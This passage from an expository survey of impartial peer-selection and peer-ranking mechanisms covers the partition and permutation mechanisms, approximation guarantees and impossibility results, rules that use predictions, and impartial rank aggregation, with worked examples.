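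A group with money could also pay the losers. Alon and colleagues note that if winning is worth one unit to everyone, paying each loser one unit removes the motive to lie, and the rule can select the agents with the most nominations. The organisers could pay only the losers who would have won by lying, but in some situations that includes every loser.

These results assume that agents care only about their own selection. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) studies agents who also want their friends to win and their enemies to lose. An organiser has one grant to give to a needy agent, and the agents all know who is needy. If the organiser does not know who is friends with whom, no rule, even one that uses chance, can both make honesty every agent's best policy and ensure that a needy agent gets the grant. If the organiser knows which agents are neutral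 towards each other, a rule can do both as long as any two agents have a neutral colleague in common. The organiser then judges each agent only on reports from neutral colleagues. This result depends on honest agents agreeing about who is needy, whereas honest nominations for a prize usually differ.

### Are the bad cases rare?

The theorems show that every impartial rule of a certain kind fails in at least one situation, but they don't show how often it fails. A group might reasonably accept a rule that fails only in situations the group will never face. Alon and colleagues' measure also exaggerates some failures. It counts choosing an agent with no nominations over an agent with one as a complete failure, although little may be lost.

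This objection has considerable force when each agent can cast at most one nomination. *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* (Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) measures the shortfall in nominations instead of as a share. It gives an impartial rule that doesn't use chance and may select nobody. With n agents, the rule's choice is never more than √(8n) nominations behind the leader. With 10,000 agents the shortfall is at most 282, so a candidate with thousands of nominations cannot lose to one with a handful.

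The objection is much weaker when agents may nominate as many colleagues as they like. The same paper proves that every impartial rule that doesn't use chance, even one that may withhold the prize, will then in some case select nobody or someone with no nominations, even though all the others nominated one agent. Measured by the largest possible shortfall, no such rule does better than one that never selects anyone. The proof doesn't show how likely such a case is.

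Estimating that likelihood requires assumptions about how people vote. Holzman and Moulin argue that their district rule would seldom need its default agent, because people tend to nominate colleagues from their own field and many districts are unlikely to all be deadlocked. If each of ten districts independently had an even chance of producing a local winner, the default agent would win by default about once in a thousand votes. But this is only a plausible guess, and agents may not vote independently. Friends of the default agent would have a reason to scatter their nominations so that nobody in their districts reached a majority.

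Organisers may also have prior information about voters' preferences or each candidate's popularity. *Impartial selection with prior information* (2021) uses it to choose a default agent who is likely to have many nominations. If the default is poorly chosen, the winner's shortfall in nominations can grow in proportion to the size of the group. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025) find that when the prediction is wrong, no rule that chooses a single winner without randomness can guarantee any fixed share of the highest nomination total. Always selecting the predicted favourite is optimal when the prediction is right, but it guarantees nothing when the prediction is wrong, and it ignores the nominations.

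## How close can impartial rules come to choosing the most-nominated candidate?

An impartial rule that always picks one winner without using chance cannot guarantee that the winner has any fixed positive share of the highest nomination total. A lottery can do much better, but its guarantee holds only on average. A lottery with one winner is α-optimal if, whatever the nominations are, the winner has on average at least α × Δ nominations, where Δ is the highest total.

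### Splitting the group in two

Alon and colleagues proposed a partition mechanism in which a coin toss for each agent decides whether that agent is a judge or is eligible to win. The eligible agent with the most nominations from judges wins. The mechanism is impartial because judges cannot win and nominations by eligible agents don't count.

The guarantee follows from two coin tosses. The leader is eligible with probability 1/2. Each of the leader's nominators is a judge with probability 1/2, so an eligible leader has Δ/2 counted nominations on average. The winner has at least as many counted nominations as an eligible leader. When the leader is a judge, the winner may have no nominations at all. The average is therefore at least

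1/2 × Δ/2 = Δ/4.

The rule can perform this badly when there is only one nomination. If A nominates B and nobody else nominates anyone, the nomination counts only when A is a judge and B is eligible, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, in a large group, the winner is almost always someone with no nominations.

Fischer and Klimm show that this is the rule's worst case. When Δ is an even number, the guaranteed share is at least

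1/2 − C(Δ, Δ/2) / 2^(Δ+2),

where C(Δ, Δ/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the leader's nominators. This gives 3/8 for a leader with two nominations, 0.41 for one with four and 0.48 for one with a hundred. The share cannot pass one half, because the leader is a judge half of the time, and everybody else may have no nominations.

To do better, a rule has to use more of the nominations. Fischer and Klimm's rule divides the agents into k groups at random. The first group judges the second, the first two judge the third, and so on, while the rule keeps track of the best agent so far. They prove a guarantee of (k − 1)/2k, which is 1/3 for three groups and 9/20 for ten. As the number of groups grows, each agent ends up alone in a group, and the rule becomes the permutation mechanism.

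### Taking agents in random order

The permutation mechanism works as follows:

1. Put the agents in random order. The first is the provisional winner, with a score of zero.
2. Take the next agent and count the nominations this newcomer has from earlier agents, ignoring any from the provisional winner.
3. If the count is at least the provisional winner's score, the newcomer takes over. The newcomer's score is the number of nominations from all earlier agents, including the one just displaced.
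4. Continue to the end of the order. The last provisional winner gets the prize.

Suppose that A, B and D nominate C, while C and E nominate D. C leads with three nominations to D's two. The result depends on the order:

- **A-B-D-E-C:** None of the first four has a nomination from an earlier agent, so each displaces the one before with a count of zero. C comes last, with nominations from A, B and D, and wins.
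- **C-D-A-B-E:** C starts as provisional winner. The rule ignores C's nomination of D for now, but a count of zero is enough for D to take over from C. C's nomination then counts, so D has a score of one. Nobody after D has any nominations, and D wins.
- **D-C-A-B-E:** This time C displaces D, gains D's nomination and wins.

C wins in 74 of the 120 possible orders and D wins in the other 46. The winner has about 2.6 nominations on average, or 87 per cent of C's three.

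The second order shows why the rule is impartial. If C nominated nobody, D would still displace C, but with a score of zero. A, B and E would then displace one another in turn, and E would win. C's nomination decides whether D or E wins, but C loses either way. In general, an agent's nomination counts only once the agent can no longer win.

The rule must ignore the provisional winner's nomination. In the order A-C-D-E-B, C is the provisional winner with one nomination when D's turn comes, and D's only earlier nomination is from C. If that nomination counted, D would tie with C and replace C as provisional winner, which C could have prevented by not nominating D.

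Fischer and Klimm prove that the permutation mechanism is 1/2-optimal by treating it as the limit of their rule with k groups. A shorter proof uses Bousquet, Norin and Vetta's observation that no agent has more nominations from earlier agents than the winner does.

To see why, let m be the largest number of nominations that any agent has from earlier agents. When an agent with m such nominations comes up, the rule ignores at most one of them, so the agent's count is at least m − 1. If the agent fails to take over, the provisional winner's score must already be m. Either way, the provisional winner now has a score of m, and that score never falls afterwards.

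The winner therefore has at least as many nominations as the leader receives from earlier agents. Each of the leader's nominators is equally likely to come before or after the leader, so on average half of them come before, and the winner has at least Δ/2 nominations on average.

This improvement reduces privacy. Fischer and Klimm point out that the permutation mechanism has to process nominations one agent at a time, which may matter if agents don't want others to know whom they nominated. If the organisers instead divide agents into a few large groups, they can process each group's nominations together, which gives partial anonymity but a weaker guarantee.

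### Why no lottery can guarantee more than half

Suppose A and B nominate each other. They cannot both have a better than even chance of winning, so at least one of them, say A, wins with probability 1/2 or less. If A then withdraws its nomination of B, an impartial rule must leave A's chance of winning unchanged. A is now the only agent with a nomination, so the winner has at most 1/2 a nomination on average, compared with one for the most-nominated agent.

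Adding agents who nominate nobody doesn't change the argument, so the ceiling applies to groups of every size. The permutation mechanism reaches this ceiling, so its guarantee is the best possible for an impartial rule when agents may nominate any number of colleagues. But the proof relies on agents being able to abstain and on the leader receiving only one nomination. If either condition doesn't hold, a rule might guarantee more.

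### One nomination each

If every agent must nominate exactly one colleague, the permutation mechanism is 2/3-optimal. Cembrano and colleagues proved this, improving on an earlier guarantee of 67/108, or about 0.62. They also worked out how the guarantee depends on the leader's total. For an even Δ it is

(3Δ + 2) / (4Δ + 4),

and for an odd Δ above one it is the same as for Δ − 1. A leader with two nominations gives the worst case, 2/3. The share is 0.70 for a leader with four nominations and 0.73 for one with ten, and it approaches 3/4 as the total grows.

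The 2/3 comes from a case where each agent in a long chain nominates the next, the leader has two nominations, and nearly everyone else has one. The leader is sure to win if both nominators come earlier in the order, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the leader has at most one nomination from earlier agents, and in a long chain somebody later in the order almost always matches that. The winner's average is therefore close to 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3 nominations, two thirds of the leader's total.

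Cembrano and colleagues also found a rule with a slightly better guarantee, 2105/3147, or about 0.669. For groups of six or more, it runs the permutation mechanism about 79 per cent of the time. Otherwise it runs a second rule that does well where the permutation mechanism is weakest, when the leader has two or three nominations and nobody else has more than one. The gain is too small to matter in practice, but it proves that the permutation mechanism is not the best rule for single nominations.

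No impartial rule can guarantee more than 76/105, or about 0.724, for every group size. This limit comes from groups of seven. For larger groups, the proven upper bound rises towards 3/4, and nobody has shown whether a rule can get that close.

In an intermediate case, agents must nominate at least one colleague but may nominate more. For this case, Fischer and Klimm prove that the permutation mechanism's guarantee is between 7/12 and 2/3, and that no impartial rule can guarantee more than 3/4.

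### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship lets a randomly drawn agent choose the winner. If each agent makes one nomination, an agent's chance of winning is the number of nominations they receive divided by the size of the group. Cembrano and colleagues show that in groups of up to five, the winner's expected number of nominations is at least 1/2 + 1/n of the highest number any agent receives, or 0.7 with five agents. Their best rule uses random dictatorship for groups of this size.

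Selecting the nominee of one randomly drawn agent works much less well in large groups. Suppose that in a group of 100, one agent has ten nominations, ninety have one each, and nine have none. The most-nominated agent wins only a tenth of the time, and the winner has 1.9 nominations on average, 19 per cent of the leader's total.

The main attraction of random dictatorship is that it works with anonymous ballots. Holzman and Moulin's argument about anonymous ballots also applies to lotteries: if an impartial rule uses only the totals, an agent's chance of winning can depend only on that agent's own total. When a nomination moves from A to B, A must lose what B gains, because nobody else's chance changes. Every nomination must therefore add the same amount to an agent's chance. If agents with no nominations never win, that amount must be 1/n, and the rule is random dictatorship. Any impartial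 lottery that favours the leader more strongly, while still never choosing someone nobody nominated, must use information about who nominated whom.

Cembrano and colleagues note that Mackenzie gave a general description in 2015 of the impartial lotteries that treat all agents alike. This class is larger than the class of lotteries with anonymous ballots, because a rule can take into account who nominated whom without favouring anyone by name.

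### Is a lottery fair?

An agent who loses despite having the most nominations may reasonably object to a guarantee that holds only on average. In the five-agent example, C has more support than D but loses in 46 of the 120 orders, for reasons unrelated to what anyone thinks of either. If the prize is awarded only once, C has no later draw that could offset this bad luck.

The usual defence of a random order is that agents in the same position have the same chance before the draw. A fixed order is just as arbitrary, and it favours the same people every time. Organisers can also hold the draw in public so that nobody suspects them of choosing the order.

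The objection is more serious for some rules than for others. When each agent makes one nomination, an agent whom everyone else nominates loses half of the time under the two-group partition, because the coin makes that agent a judge. Under the permutation mechanism, the same agent loses only if they come first in the order, so in a group of 100 they win 99 per cent of the time. Holzman and Moulin's proof implies that no impartial lottery can do better if it treats agents alike and never selects someone without a nomination. The objection to the permutation mechanism is therefore stronger in a close contest than when there is an overwhelming favourite.

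### Leaders with many nominations

The ceiling of one half comes from a case with a single nomination, where the rule either counts the leader's only support or misses it. When the leader has thousands of nominations, a small random sample of judges gives a good estimate of everyone's support. Judges are ineligible to win, but the leader is unlikely to be in such a small sample.

Suppose that in a group of 10,000, the leader has 5,000 nominations and the runner-up 4,000. The organisers draw 500 judges at random and select the person outside the sample with the most nominations from the judges. The leader can expect about 250 of these nominations and the runner-up about 200. Sampling error would put the runner-up ahead at most about one per cent of the time. The leader is drawn as a judge, and so cannot win, 5 per cent of the time. Allowing for both, the leader wins in roughly 94 per cent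 of draws.

Bousquet, Norin and Vetta were the first to use this idea to exceed one half. Their slicing mechanism, published in 2014, guarantees a share that approaches 1 as the leader's total grows, even if agents may nominate any number of colleagues. They also showed that the permutation mechanism does much better when the leader has many nominations.

Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2019), in *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees*, propose measuring a rule by how many fewer nominations the winner has than the most-nominated candidate. They calculate that the slicing mechanism has a shortfall of order n^(8/9) in a group of n agents, and show that sampling judges, as in the example above, reduces this to order n^(2/3) × (ln n)^(1/3).

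With one nomination each, they reduce it further, to order √n, by using the sample differently:

1. Draw about √n agents at random. They cannot win.
2. Make a shortlist of everyone outside the sample whom at least one of them nominates. If the shortlist is empty, nobody wins.
3. Select the person on the shortlist with the most nominations from everyone who is not on it.

The rule is impartial because agents cannot put themselves on the shortlist, and once they are on it their own nominations don't count. The winner tends to fall only a little short of the leader's number of nominations. The k sampled agents make one nomination each, so they shortlist at most k people, and the rule ignores at most k of the leader's nominations if the leader is on the shortlist. A leader with many nominations is very likely to be on it. For 10,000 agents and a sample of 70, the paper's formula gives an average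 shortfall of at most about 279 nominations.

### One or two winners

Allowing a rule to select either one or two winners can remove the need for chance. In *Impartial Selection and the Power of Up to Two Choices*, Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm (2017) run the permutation mechanism on a fixed order, then in reverse, and select the winner of each run.

In the five-agent example, C wins with the order A-B-D-E-C and D wins when the rule runs through that order backwards, so both get prizes. Together they have all five nominations. With the order D-C-A-B-E, C wins in both directions and is the only winner.

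The winners together always have at least Δ nominations. Each of the leader's nominators comes before the leader in one of the two directions, and the winner in each direction has at least as many nominations from earlier agents as the leader does. Adding these nominations across the two directions therefore gives at least Δ. This holds even if the same agent wins in both directions, because different nominations are counted in each. The leader has at least half of the top two agents' combined total, so the rule is 1/2-optimal for two prizes.

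No deterministic rule can do better. Suppose a rule may select up to k winners, and k + 1 agents nominate one another in a circle. At least one of them loses. If that agent withdraws the nomination it made, impartiality requires that it still lose. Only k agents are now nominated, and the loser is one of them, so the rule selects at most k − 1 of these k agents. For two prizes, this gives a ceiling of 1/2. For one prize the ceiling is zero, so a deterministic rule cannot guarantee any share even if it may withhold the prize.

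Randomization also improves the guarantee for two prizes. Running a random order in both directions is 2/3-optimal, and no impartial rule that selects up to two agents can guarantee more than 3/4. If the rule must select exactly two, the best guarantee Bjelde and colleagues prove is 7/12, and no impartial rule can guarantee more than 2/3. So allowing a rule to select fewer agents can increase the expected total nominations of those selected, even though each unused prize reduces that total.

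For three agents and up to two prizes, Bjelde and colleagues found a rule that reaches 3/4. Under this rule, getting more nominations sometimes lowers an agent's chance of winning. They show that any rule that reaches 3/4 in this setting must have this feature, but admit that it is difficult to justify. A group might well prefer the 2/3 rule, which is easier to explain.

For single nominations, Tamura and Ohseto proposed a different rule in 2014, now called plurality with runner-up. It selects every agent who would come first if that agent's own nomination were removed, with ties broken by a fixed order. The leader always qualifies, because removing the leader's nomination can only lower other agents' totals. At most one other agent can qualify, and that agent must have nominated the leader and be no more than one nomination behind.

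In the earlier example, A nominates B, B nominates C, C nominates A, and the tie-break favours A. If A nominates C instead, A loses under an ordinary vote count. Under Tamura and Ohseto's rule, A still wins after the switch and C becomes a second winner, so A gains nothing by hiding an honest opinion.

This rule always selects an agent whom everyone else nominates and never selects an agent whom nobody nominates. Holzman and Moulin proved that an impartial rule with exactly one winner cannot do both. However, the organisers must be willing to award a second prize when the result is close. The best known lottery for single nominations uses a randomised version of this rule, adjusted to select only one agent.

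### Larger sets of winners

For exactly k winners, Bjelde and colleagues divide the agents into k random groups and select one from each. Within a group, they use the permutation mechanism but also count every nomination from outside the group. The guaranteed share is

k/(k + 1) × [1 − ((k − 1)/k)^(k+1)],

which is about 0.60 for three winners and approaches 0.63 as k grows. For very large k, Alon and colleagues have a different partition rule whose share approaches 1.

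Rules that don't use randomness guarantee much less. A group with k prizes could go through the agents in a fixed order, once in each direction, and award only one or two of the prizes, but this guarantees just 1/k of the highest possible total of nominations. Dividing the agents into fixed groups fails because all the nominations might be between members of the same group, and the rule ignores those.

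Cembrano and colleagues avoid this by entering each agent in two contests that have no rivals in common. Everyone outside a contest judges the agents in it, so a nomination excluded from one contest counts in the other. There are k contests, but an agent can win both of its contests, so the number of winners is between k/2 and k when k is even. The rule also works with scores instead of nominations.

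With n agents and k prizes, where k is even and at least 2√n, the newer rule guarantees a share of 1/⌈2n/k⌉ of the best total (the brackets mean rounding up). For 50 prizes and 100 agents, this is a quarter, compared with a fiftieth for the older method. It has been proven that no impartial rule can guarantee more than 49/50 in this case, so a much better rule may exist.

### Sometimes no winner

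When each agent can make at most one nomination, a rule that requires an absolute majority is impartial, but it selects no one if the leading candidate falls just short of a majority.

If the bar is lowered, several agents can qualify, and their nominations can then affect one another's totals. Cembrano and colleagues handle this with two thresholds. Starting with the highest total, their rule deletes the nominations made by each agent whose total is at or above the lower threshold, updating the totals after each deletion. When no such agents are left to process, it selects the agent with the highest remaining total, if that total reaches the upper threshold. If the thresholds are set correctly, no agent who reaches the upper one can influence which nominations the rule deletes.

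This rule's shortfall is at most √(8n). The guarantee is uninformative in groups of nine or fewer, because √(8n) is then greater than n − 1, the most nominations an agent can receive.

The guarantee also weakens as agents make more nominations. If each agent can make up to about n^κ nominations, where κ is between 0 and 1, the shortfall is of order n^((1+κ)/2). This is √n when κ is 0 and n^(3/4) when κ is 1/2. When κ is 1, so that agents can nominate everyone else, the shortfall is of order n and the guarantee is trivial. The sampling rule of Caragiannis and colleagues still gives a useful limit in that case because it uses chance.

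### Using an outside prediction

With chance, a rule can benefit from a forecast of who will get the most nominations without relying on it completely. Cembrano and colleagues use two measures to compare such rules:

- **Consistency** is the share of the best total that the rule guarantees when the prediction is correct.
- **Robustness** is the share it guarantees however wrong the prediction is.

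Always following the prediction scores 1 and 0, while the ordinary permutation mechanism, which ignores it, scores 1/2 on both.

Their rule adjusts the permutation mechanism to fall between these two. Every agent except the predicted one gets a random position between 0 and 1. The predicted agent gets a fixed position ρ between 1/2 and 1, which the organisers choose according to how much they trust the prediction. The rule then goes through the agents in order of position.

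If the prediction is correct, each of the leader's nominators comes before the leader with probability ρ, so the consistency is ρ. If it is wrong, the real leader may have a nomination from the predicted agent, which counts only if the leader's position is above ρ, and this happens with probability 1 − ρ. Each of the leader's other nominators comes before the leader with probability 1/2, which is at least 1 − ρ, so the robustness is 1 − ρ. If ρ is 3/4, for example, the rule guarantees three quarters of the best total when the prediction is right and one quarter when it is wrong.

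Cembrano and colleagues prove that consistency and robustness cannot add up to more than 1 in this setting, so the trade-off is the best possible. A group could get the same two numbers by following the prediction with probability 2ρ − 1 and otherwise running the ordinary permutation mechanism. But when ρ is 3/4, that mixture would ignore the nominations half of the time, even if everyone nominated the same unpredicted agent. In a large group, Cembrano and colleagues' rule would almost always select that agent.

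The trade-off is better when each agent makes one nomination. Placing the predicted agent last ensures that all nominations for that agent count, so the consistency is 1. The only nomination the rule can never count is the one the predicted agent makes. If another agent leads with at least two nominations, at least one of them may therefore count, and the robustness is 1/2. Consistency and robustness cannot add up to more than 3/2 in this setting, so no rule with a consistency of 1 can have a robustness above 1/2.

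The table compares the guaranteed shares. "Any" means that agents may nominate as many or as few colleagues as they like.

| Winners | Nominations per agent | Rule | Guaranteed share | Proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | any | two-group partition | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| one | any | permutation mechanism | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| one | at least one | permutation mechanism | 7/12 | 3/4 |
| one | exactly one | permutation mechanism | 2/3 | 0.724 over all group sizes, near 3/4 for large groups |
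| one | exactly one | best known mixture | 0.669 | same as above |
| one or two | any | fixed order in both directions, no chance | 1/2 | 1/2 without chance |
| one or two | any | random order in both directions | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| exactly two | any | two groups, one winner from each | 7/12 | 2/3 |
| up to k | any | two contests per agent, no chance | 1/⌈2n/k⌉ for even k of at least 2√n | (k − 1)/k without chance |
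| one, with a prediction | any | predicted agent at position ρ | ρ if right, 1 − ρ if wrong | the two add up to 1 |
| one, with a prediction | exactly one | predicted agent last | 1 if right, 1/2 if wrong | the two add up to 3/2 |

With two prizes, a prediction can help without weakening the guarantee. Cembrano and colleagues put the two predicted agents at opposite ends of a fixed order and run the rule in both directions. Each predicted agent comes last in one direction, where all of their nominations count. The consistency is 1, and the robustness is 1/2, which is the most any deterministic rule can guarantee for two prizes even without a prediction.

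To choose k winners, the rule puts one predicted agent in each of k groups and assigns everyone else at random. With ten winners and ρ at 1/2, it guarantees 95 per cent of the best possible total if the prediction is right and 59 per cent if it is wrong. The corresponding rule without a prediction guarantees 62 per cent, so using a prediction raises the guarantee by 33 percentage points if it is right and lowers it by about three if it is wrong.

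If a prediction is slightly wrong, so that the predicted agents' combined total is a fraction η below the best possible total, a rule with consistency α still guarantees at least α(1 − η) of the best possible total. Predicting a close runner-up is therefore nearly as useful as predicting the leader.

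## Can a group rank all its own members impartially?

A group that needs a complete order of its members, such as a priority list for promotions, cannot produce one impartially by applying an impartial selection rule repeatedly. Suppose the group uses the rule to fill first place, then runs it again on the remaining members to fill second. A's report cannot affect whether A comes first, but it may determine whether B or C does. A then gains by helping the stronger rival into first place, which leaves the weaker one as competition for second. Sorting agents by their shares of an impartially divided dollar also fails. *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other* (Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent can overtake a colleague by reducing the colleague's share, even though the agent's own share doesn't change.

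Ranking impartially is difficult because every place in the ranking has to go to someone. When agent A changes its report, an impartial rule has to leave A where it is and can only rearrange the others among the remaining places. With two agents, A's report cannot move A, so it cannot move B either, because B has the only other place. The same is true of B's report, so the ranking is the same whatever the two agents report.

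Impartiality requires only that an agent's report not affect the agent's own place, so an agent in third place may still influence which two colleagues are ahead. Strict impartiality rules this out by requiring that the report not affect whether the agent finishes above or below any particular colleague.

### Three agents

With three agents, an impartial rule can produce at most two different rankings. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) prove this in *Impartial Rank Aggregation* by showing that no impartial rule can produce both A B C and C A B. Suppose an impartial rule produced A B C from the reports a, b, c and C A B from the reports a′, b′, c′. If only A's report changes, from a to a′, A must stay first, so the reports a′, b, c produce either A B C or A C B.

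- **If it is A B C,** change C's report to c′. C stays third. But the reports a′, b, c′ differ from the second set only in B's report, so B must be third as well.
- **If it is A C B,** change B's report to b′. B stays third. The reports a′, b′, c differ from the second set only in C's report, so C is first and the ranking is C A B. Now change A's report back to a. A stays second. But the reports a, b′, c differ from the first set only in B's report, so B must be second too.

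The same argument rules out any other pair from A B C, C A B and B C A, and any pair from the remaining three orders. A rule can therefore produce at most two rankings, too few for every agent to be able to reach every place. In their 2011 workshop slides, *Impartial ranking of peers*, Holzman and Moulin describe the two kinds of rule that remain. Either the ranking never changes, or one agent has a fixed place and orders the other two.

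### Why pairwise unanimity fails

Larger groups have more freedom, but no impartial rule satisfies pairwise unanimity in a group of any size. If all the agents put B above C, the rule will sometimes put C above B. The proof for four agents changes one report at a time:

| Change | What follows |
|---|---|
| Everyone reports B C D A | By pairwise unanimity, the result is B C D A |
| D switches to A B C D | D stays third. Everyone still puts B above C and C above D, so B is first and C second |
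| C switches to A B C D | C stays second, and B is still above C, so B is first |
| B switches to A B C D | B stays first |
| A switches to A B C D | A was not first, so A still isn't. But everyone now reports A B C D, so A must be first |

The same argument works for larger groups if more rows are added. Randomizing the rule doesn't help if it must always respect unanimous comparisons, because every rank used in the argument is then certain.

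The result is closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that, with three or more candidates, no rule can satisfy pairwise unanimity, avoid having a dictator, and order any two candidates using only the voters' comparisons of those two. Most voting systems avoid this impossibility by giving up the last condition, which is also the most disputed. Giving it up doesn't help here, because impartiality and pairwise unanimity conflict even without that condition.

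Cembrano and colleagues therefore look at weaker requirements. Monotonicity means that if an agent moves up in somebody's report and nothing else changes, that agent doesn't move down in the result.

| Agents | Can every agent reach every place? | Can the rule return any ranking that all agents submit? |
|---|---|---|
| two or three | no | no |
| four | yes, with monotonicity | no |
| five or more | yes, with monotonicity | yes, but the known rules are not monotonic |

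The "no" for four agents in the last column comes from a computer search, and the counterexample is too large to print.

### Blocked positions

The monotonic rule uses one bit from each agent's report, namely whether the agent ranks one particular colleague, chosen in advance, above itself. For four agents, a table lists the result for each of the 16 possible combinations of bits. For five or more, Cembrano and colleagues use a system of blocked positions.

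Each agent has a default place and a bit that blocks some places for each of the other agents. An agent moves to a place other than its default only if nobody blocks that place for it. The blocks are symmetric, so anyone who keeps A out of D's default place also keeps D out of A's. Agents can therefore move only by swapping places in pairs, and every agent outside a pair blocks the swap with one value of its bit and allows it with the other.

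The vetoes must prevent any agent from making two swaps at once. For any two swaps that share an agent, the designers have some outsider block one swap by reporting 0 and the other by reporting 1, so at least one is always blocked. Cembrano and colleagues give suitable vetoes for groups of five to ten. For larger groups, they show that choosing most of the vetoes by coin toss has a positive chance of working, so a suitable choice must exist.

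In their example with six agents, the default order is A B C D E F, and one set of reports produces D B E A C F by swapping A with D and C with E. B's bit depends on how B compares itself with C. If B instead ranks C above itself, B's new bit blocks both swaps and the default order returns. B is still second, so the rule is impartial, and C rises from fifth to third, as monotonicity allows. But D also falls from first to fourth, although nobody's opinion of D has changed.

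The rule uses almost none of the information the agents submit. A ranking of ten agents contains about 22 bits, and the rule uses only one of them, a comparison between the agent who submitted the ranking and a colleague, which people may find especially hard to judge fairly. If these bits were random coin tosses, each of the 45 possible swaps would avoid all eight vetoes with probability 1/256, so the rule would return the default order at least 82 per cent of the time. The rule proves that the requirements are compatible, but a group would have little reason to use it.

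### Three decisive agents

Cembrano and colleagues' rule returns any ranking that all agents submit, yet it uses the reports of only three agents, here called A, B and C. B and C determine A's place, A and C determine B's, and A and B determine C's. The other agents fill the remaining places. The rule is impartial because no agent influences its own place, but it must also prevent any two of A, B and C from being assigned the same place.

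It does this by converting each decisive agent's ranking into a set of places. A's set includes the place where A ranks B and excludes the place where A ranks C. B's set includes C's place and excludes A's, while C's set includes A's place and excludes B's. Then:

- A takes a place inside C's set and outside B's.
- B takes a place inside A's set and outside C's.
- C takes a place inside B's set and outside A's.

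A and B cannot get the same place because one's place is inside C's set and the other's is outside it, and the same holds for the other two pairs. A place is always available as long as no set that must supply one lies wholly inside the set to be avoided. With six or more agents, the designers can ensure this by giving each decisive agent a separate list of three-place sets. Five agents need a special list. If two decisive agents submit the same ranking, the third takes its place in that ranking. If all three submit the same ranking, every other agent also takes its place in that ranking.

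Here is what can happen with six agents when B disagrees slightly with the other two:

| Agent | Ranking submitted | Must include | Must exclude | Set of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A B C D E F | 2 | 3 | 2, 4, 5 |
| B | C A B D E F | 1 | 2 | 1, 4, 5 |
| C | A B C D E F | 1 | 2 | 1, 5, 6 |

Sixth is the only place in C's set but not in B's, so A comes last. B comes second because A and C agree, and C comes first. D, E and F take the remaining places, giving C B D E F A. All three decisive agents ranked A first or second, and if B had submitted the same ranking as the others, A would have come first. The guarantee for unanimous groups therefore implies little about groups that nearly agree.

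In a group of 100, this rule ignores 97 reports. With six or more agents, a small change gives everyone some influence by letting the highest-placed agent outside the decisive three settle the order of two others. Holzman and Moulin's earlier version, also for six or more, spreads influence further by having its three leaders place a fourth agent, those four place a fifth, and so on. Holzman and Moulin suggest drawing the leaders at random so that the rule treats everyone alike.

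They also ask in their slides whether an impartial, monotonic rule can produce every possible ranking, which Cembrano and colleagues still list as an open question in 2023. The monotonic rule above can put any agent in any place, but it can't produce every combination of places. The decisive-agent rule can, but it isn't monotonic. One bit per agent can't be enough, because ten agents have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and even four possible messages each would give only 1,048,576 combinations. With more messages, it becomes much harder to check that moving a colleague up never hurts that colleague.

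### Strict impartiality

An agent may care who ranks above it as well as what place it gets. Kahng and colleagues give the example of job applicants who rank one another. The applicant in third place is more likely to be hired if the first two are weak, so a rule that only stops applicants from changing their own place still leaves them a motive to lie. In the blocked-position example, B is always second but decides whether A or D is first.

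Strict impartiality removes this motive but is very restrictive. Cembrano and colleagues report that Berga and Gjorgjiev (2014) and Alcalde-Unzu and co-authors (2022) studied it, and that no strictly impartial rule lets every agent reach every place, however large the group. If one agent's place is fixed, some positive results are possible for the others. For example, a rule could put Z last and let Z order everybody else. Nobody can then affect whether they rank above or below anyone else, but the ranking is one person's opinion. Berga and Gjorgjiev also show that strict impartiality is compatible with monotonicity and with neutrality, which broadly means that candidates' names don't matter.

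### Approximating an ordinary rule by chance

Kahng and colleagues take the more practical approach of starting from an ordinary rule, such as Borda, and looking for an impartial lottery that imitates it. Borda gives an agent n − 1 points for each report that places it first, n − 2 for each that places it second and so on, then ranks the agents by total points.

No impartial rule, even a randomized one, can reliably put everyone near their Borda place. Suppose A reports the ranking C A B and C reports B C A. Before B reports, C has three points, B has two and A has one. If B reports B A C, B finishes first with four points. If B reports A C B, B finishes last with two. An impartial rule must give B the same chances of each place in both cases, so it will often put B far from its Borda place in at least one of them. Kahng and colleagues use similar near-ties in larger groups to prove that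 no impartial rule can guarantee a better than even chance that everyone in a group of n is within n/3 places of their Borda position.

They therefore use a more forgiving standard. An agent's place counts as correct if the ordinary rule would have produced it after a small change in the shares of agents who prefer one colleague to another. This standard works for any rule that depends only on those shares, as Borda does. Their first method adapts the partition idea to rankings:

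1. Divide the agents at random into k groups of equal size.
2. Apply the ordinary rule to each group's reports separately, so that each group ranks all n agents.
3. Give each agent a 1/k chance of the place it has in each other group's ranking. Spread the remaining 1/k evenly over the places that those groups gave to their own members.
4. Draw a complete ranking that gives every agent these chances. Such a draw always exists because the chances add up to one for each agent and for each place.

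With eight agents in four groups, an agent has a 1/4 chance of getting the place chosen by each of the other three groups, and a 1/4 chance of getting one of the leftover places. The agent's own report doesn't affect these chances.

The guarantee improves slowly as the number of agents grows. For a million agents in 41 groups, it allows about a 10 per cent chance of failure and a change of about 10 percentage points in the shares. For a thousand agents in five groups, it allows an 80 per cent chance of failure and a change of 80 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee. The definition also requires every agent's place to be correct at the same time, but the proof only bounds each individual agent's chance of getting a leftover place. On average n/k agents get one, so it is safer to read the guarantee as applying to each agent separately.

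The second method draws a random committee of k agents and reserves a set of possible places for each member. With 40 agents and a committee of ten, the third member can only have place 3, 13, 23 or 33. If the other members' reports would put this member 20th, they get place 23. Once all the members have places, the committee ranks everyone else in the remaining ones. Members cannot affect their own place, and agents outside the committee have no influence on the ranking. This method allows small errors in the places so that the ranking can match the agents' opinions more closely. For a million agents and a committee of about 35,500, the failure probability and the change in shares are both at most 5 per cent, and places are off by at most 3.6 per cent of the group's size.

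In simulations with 8 to 40 agents, both methods agreed with the agents' reports nearly as often as the best possible ranking did, although the first method's results varied much more. A simple rule with no general guarantee, in which each half of the group ranks the other and the two rankings are interleaved, also came close to the best possible agreement. But the simulated agents reported honestly, and in most simulations their rankings were noisy copies of one true order. When rankings share a true order in this way, a small sample of judges knows almost as much as the whole group, which may not be true of real colleagues.

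### Evaluators who care about the whole ranking

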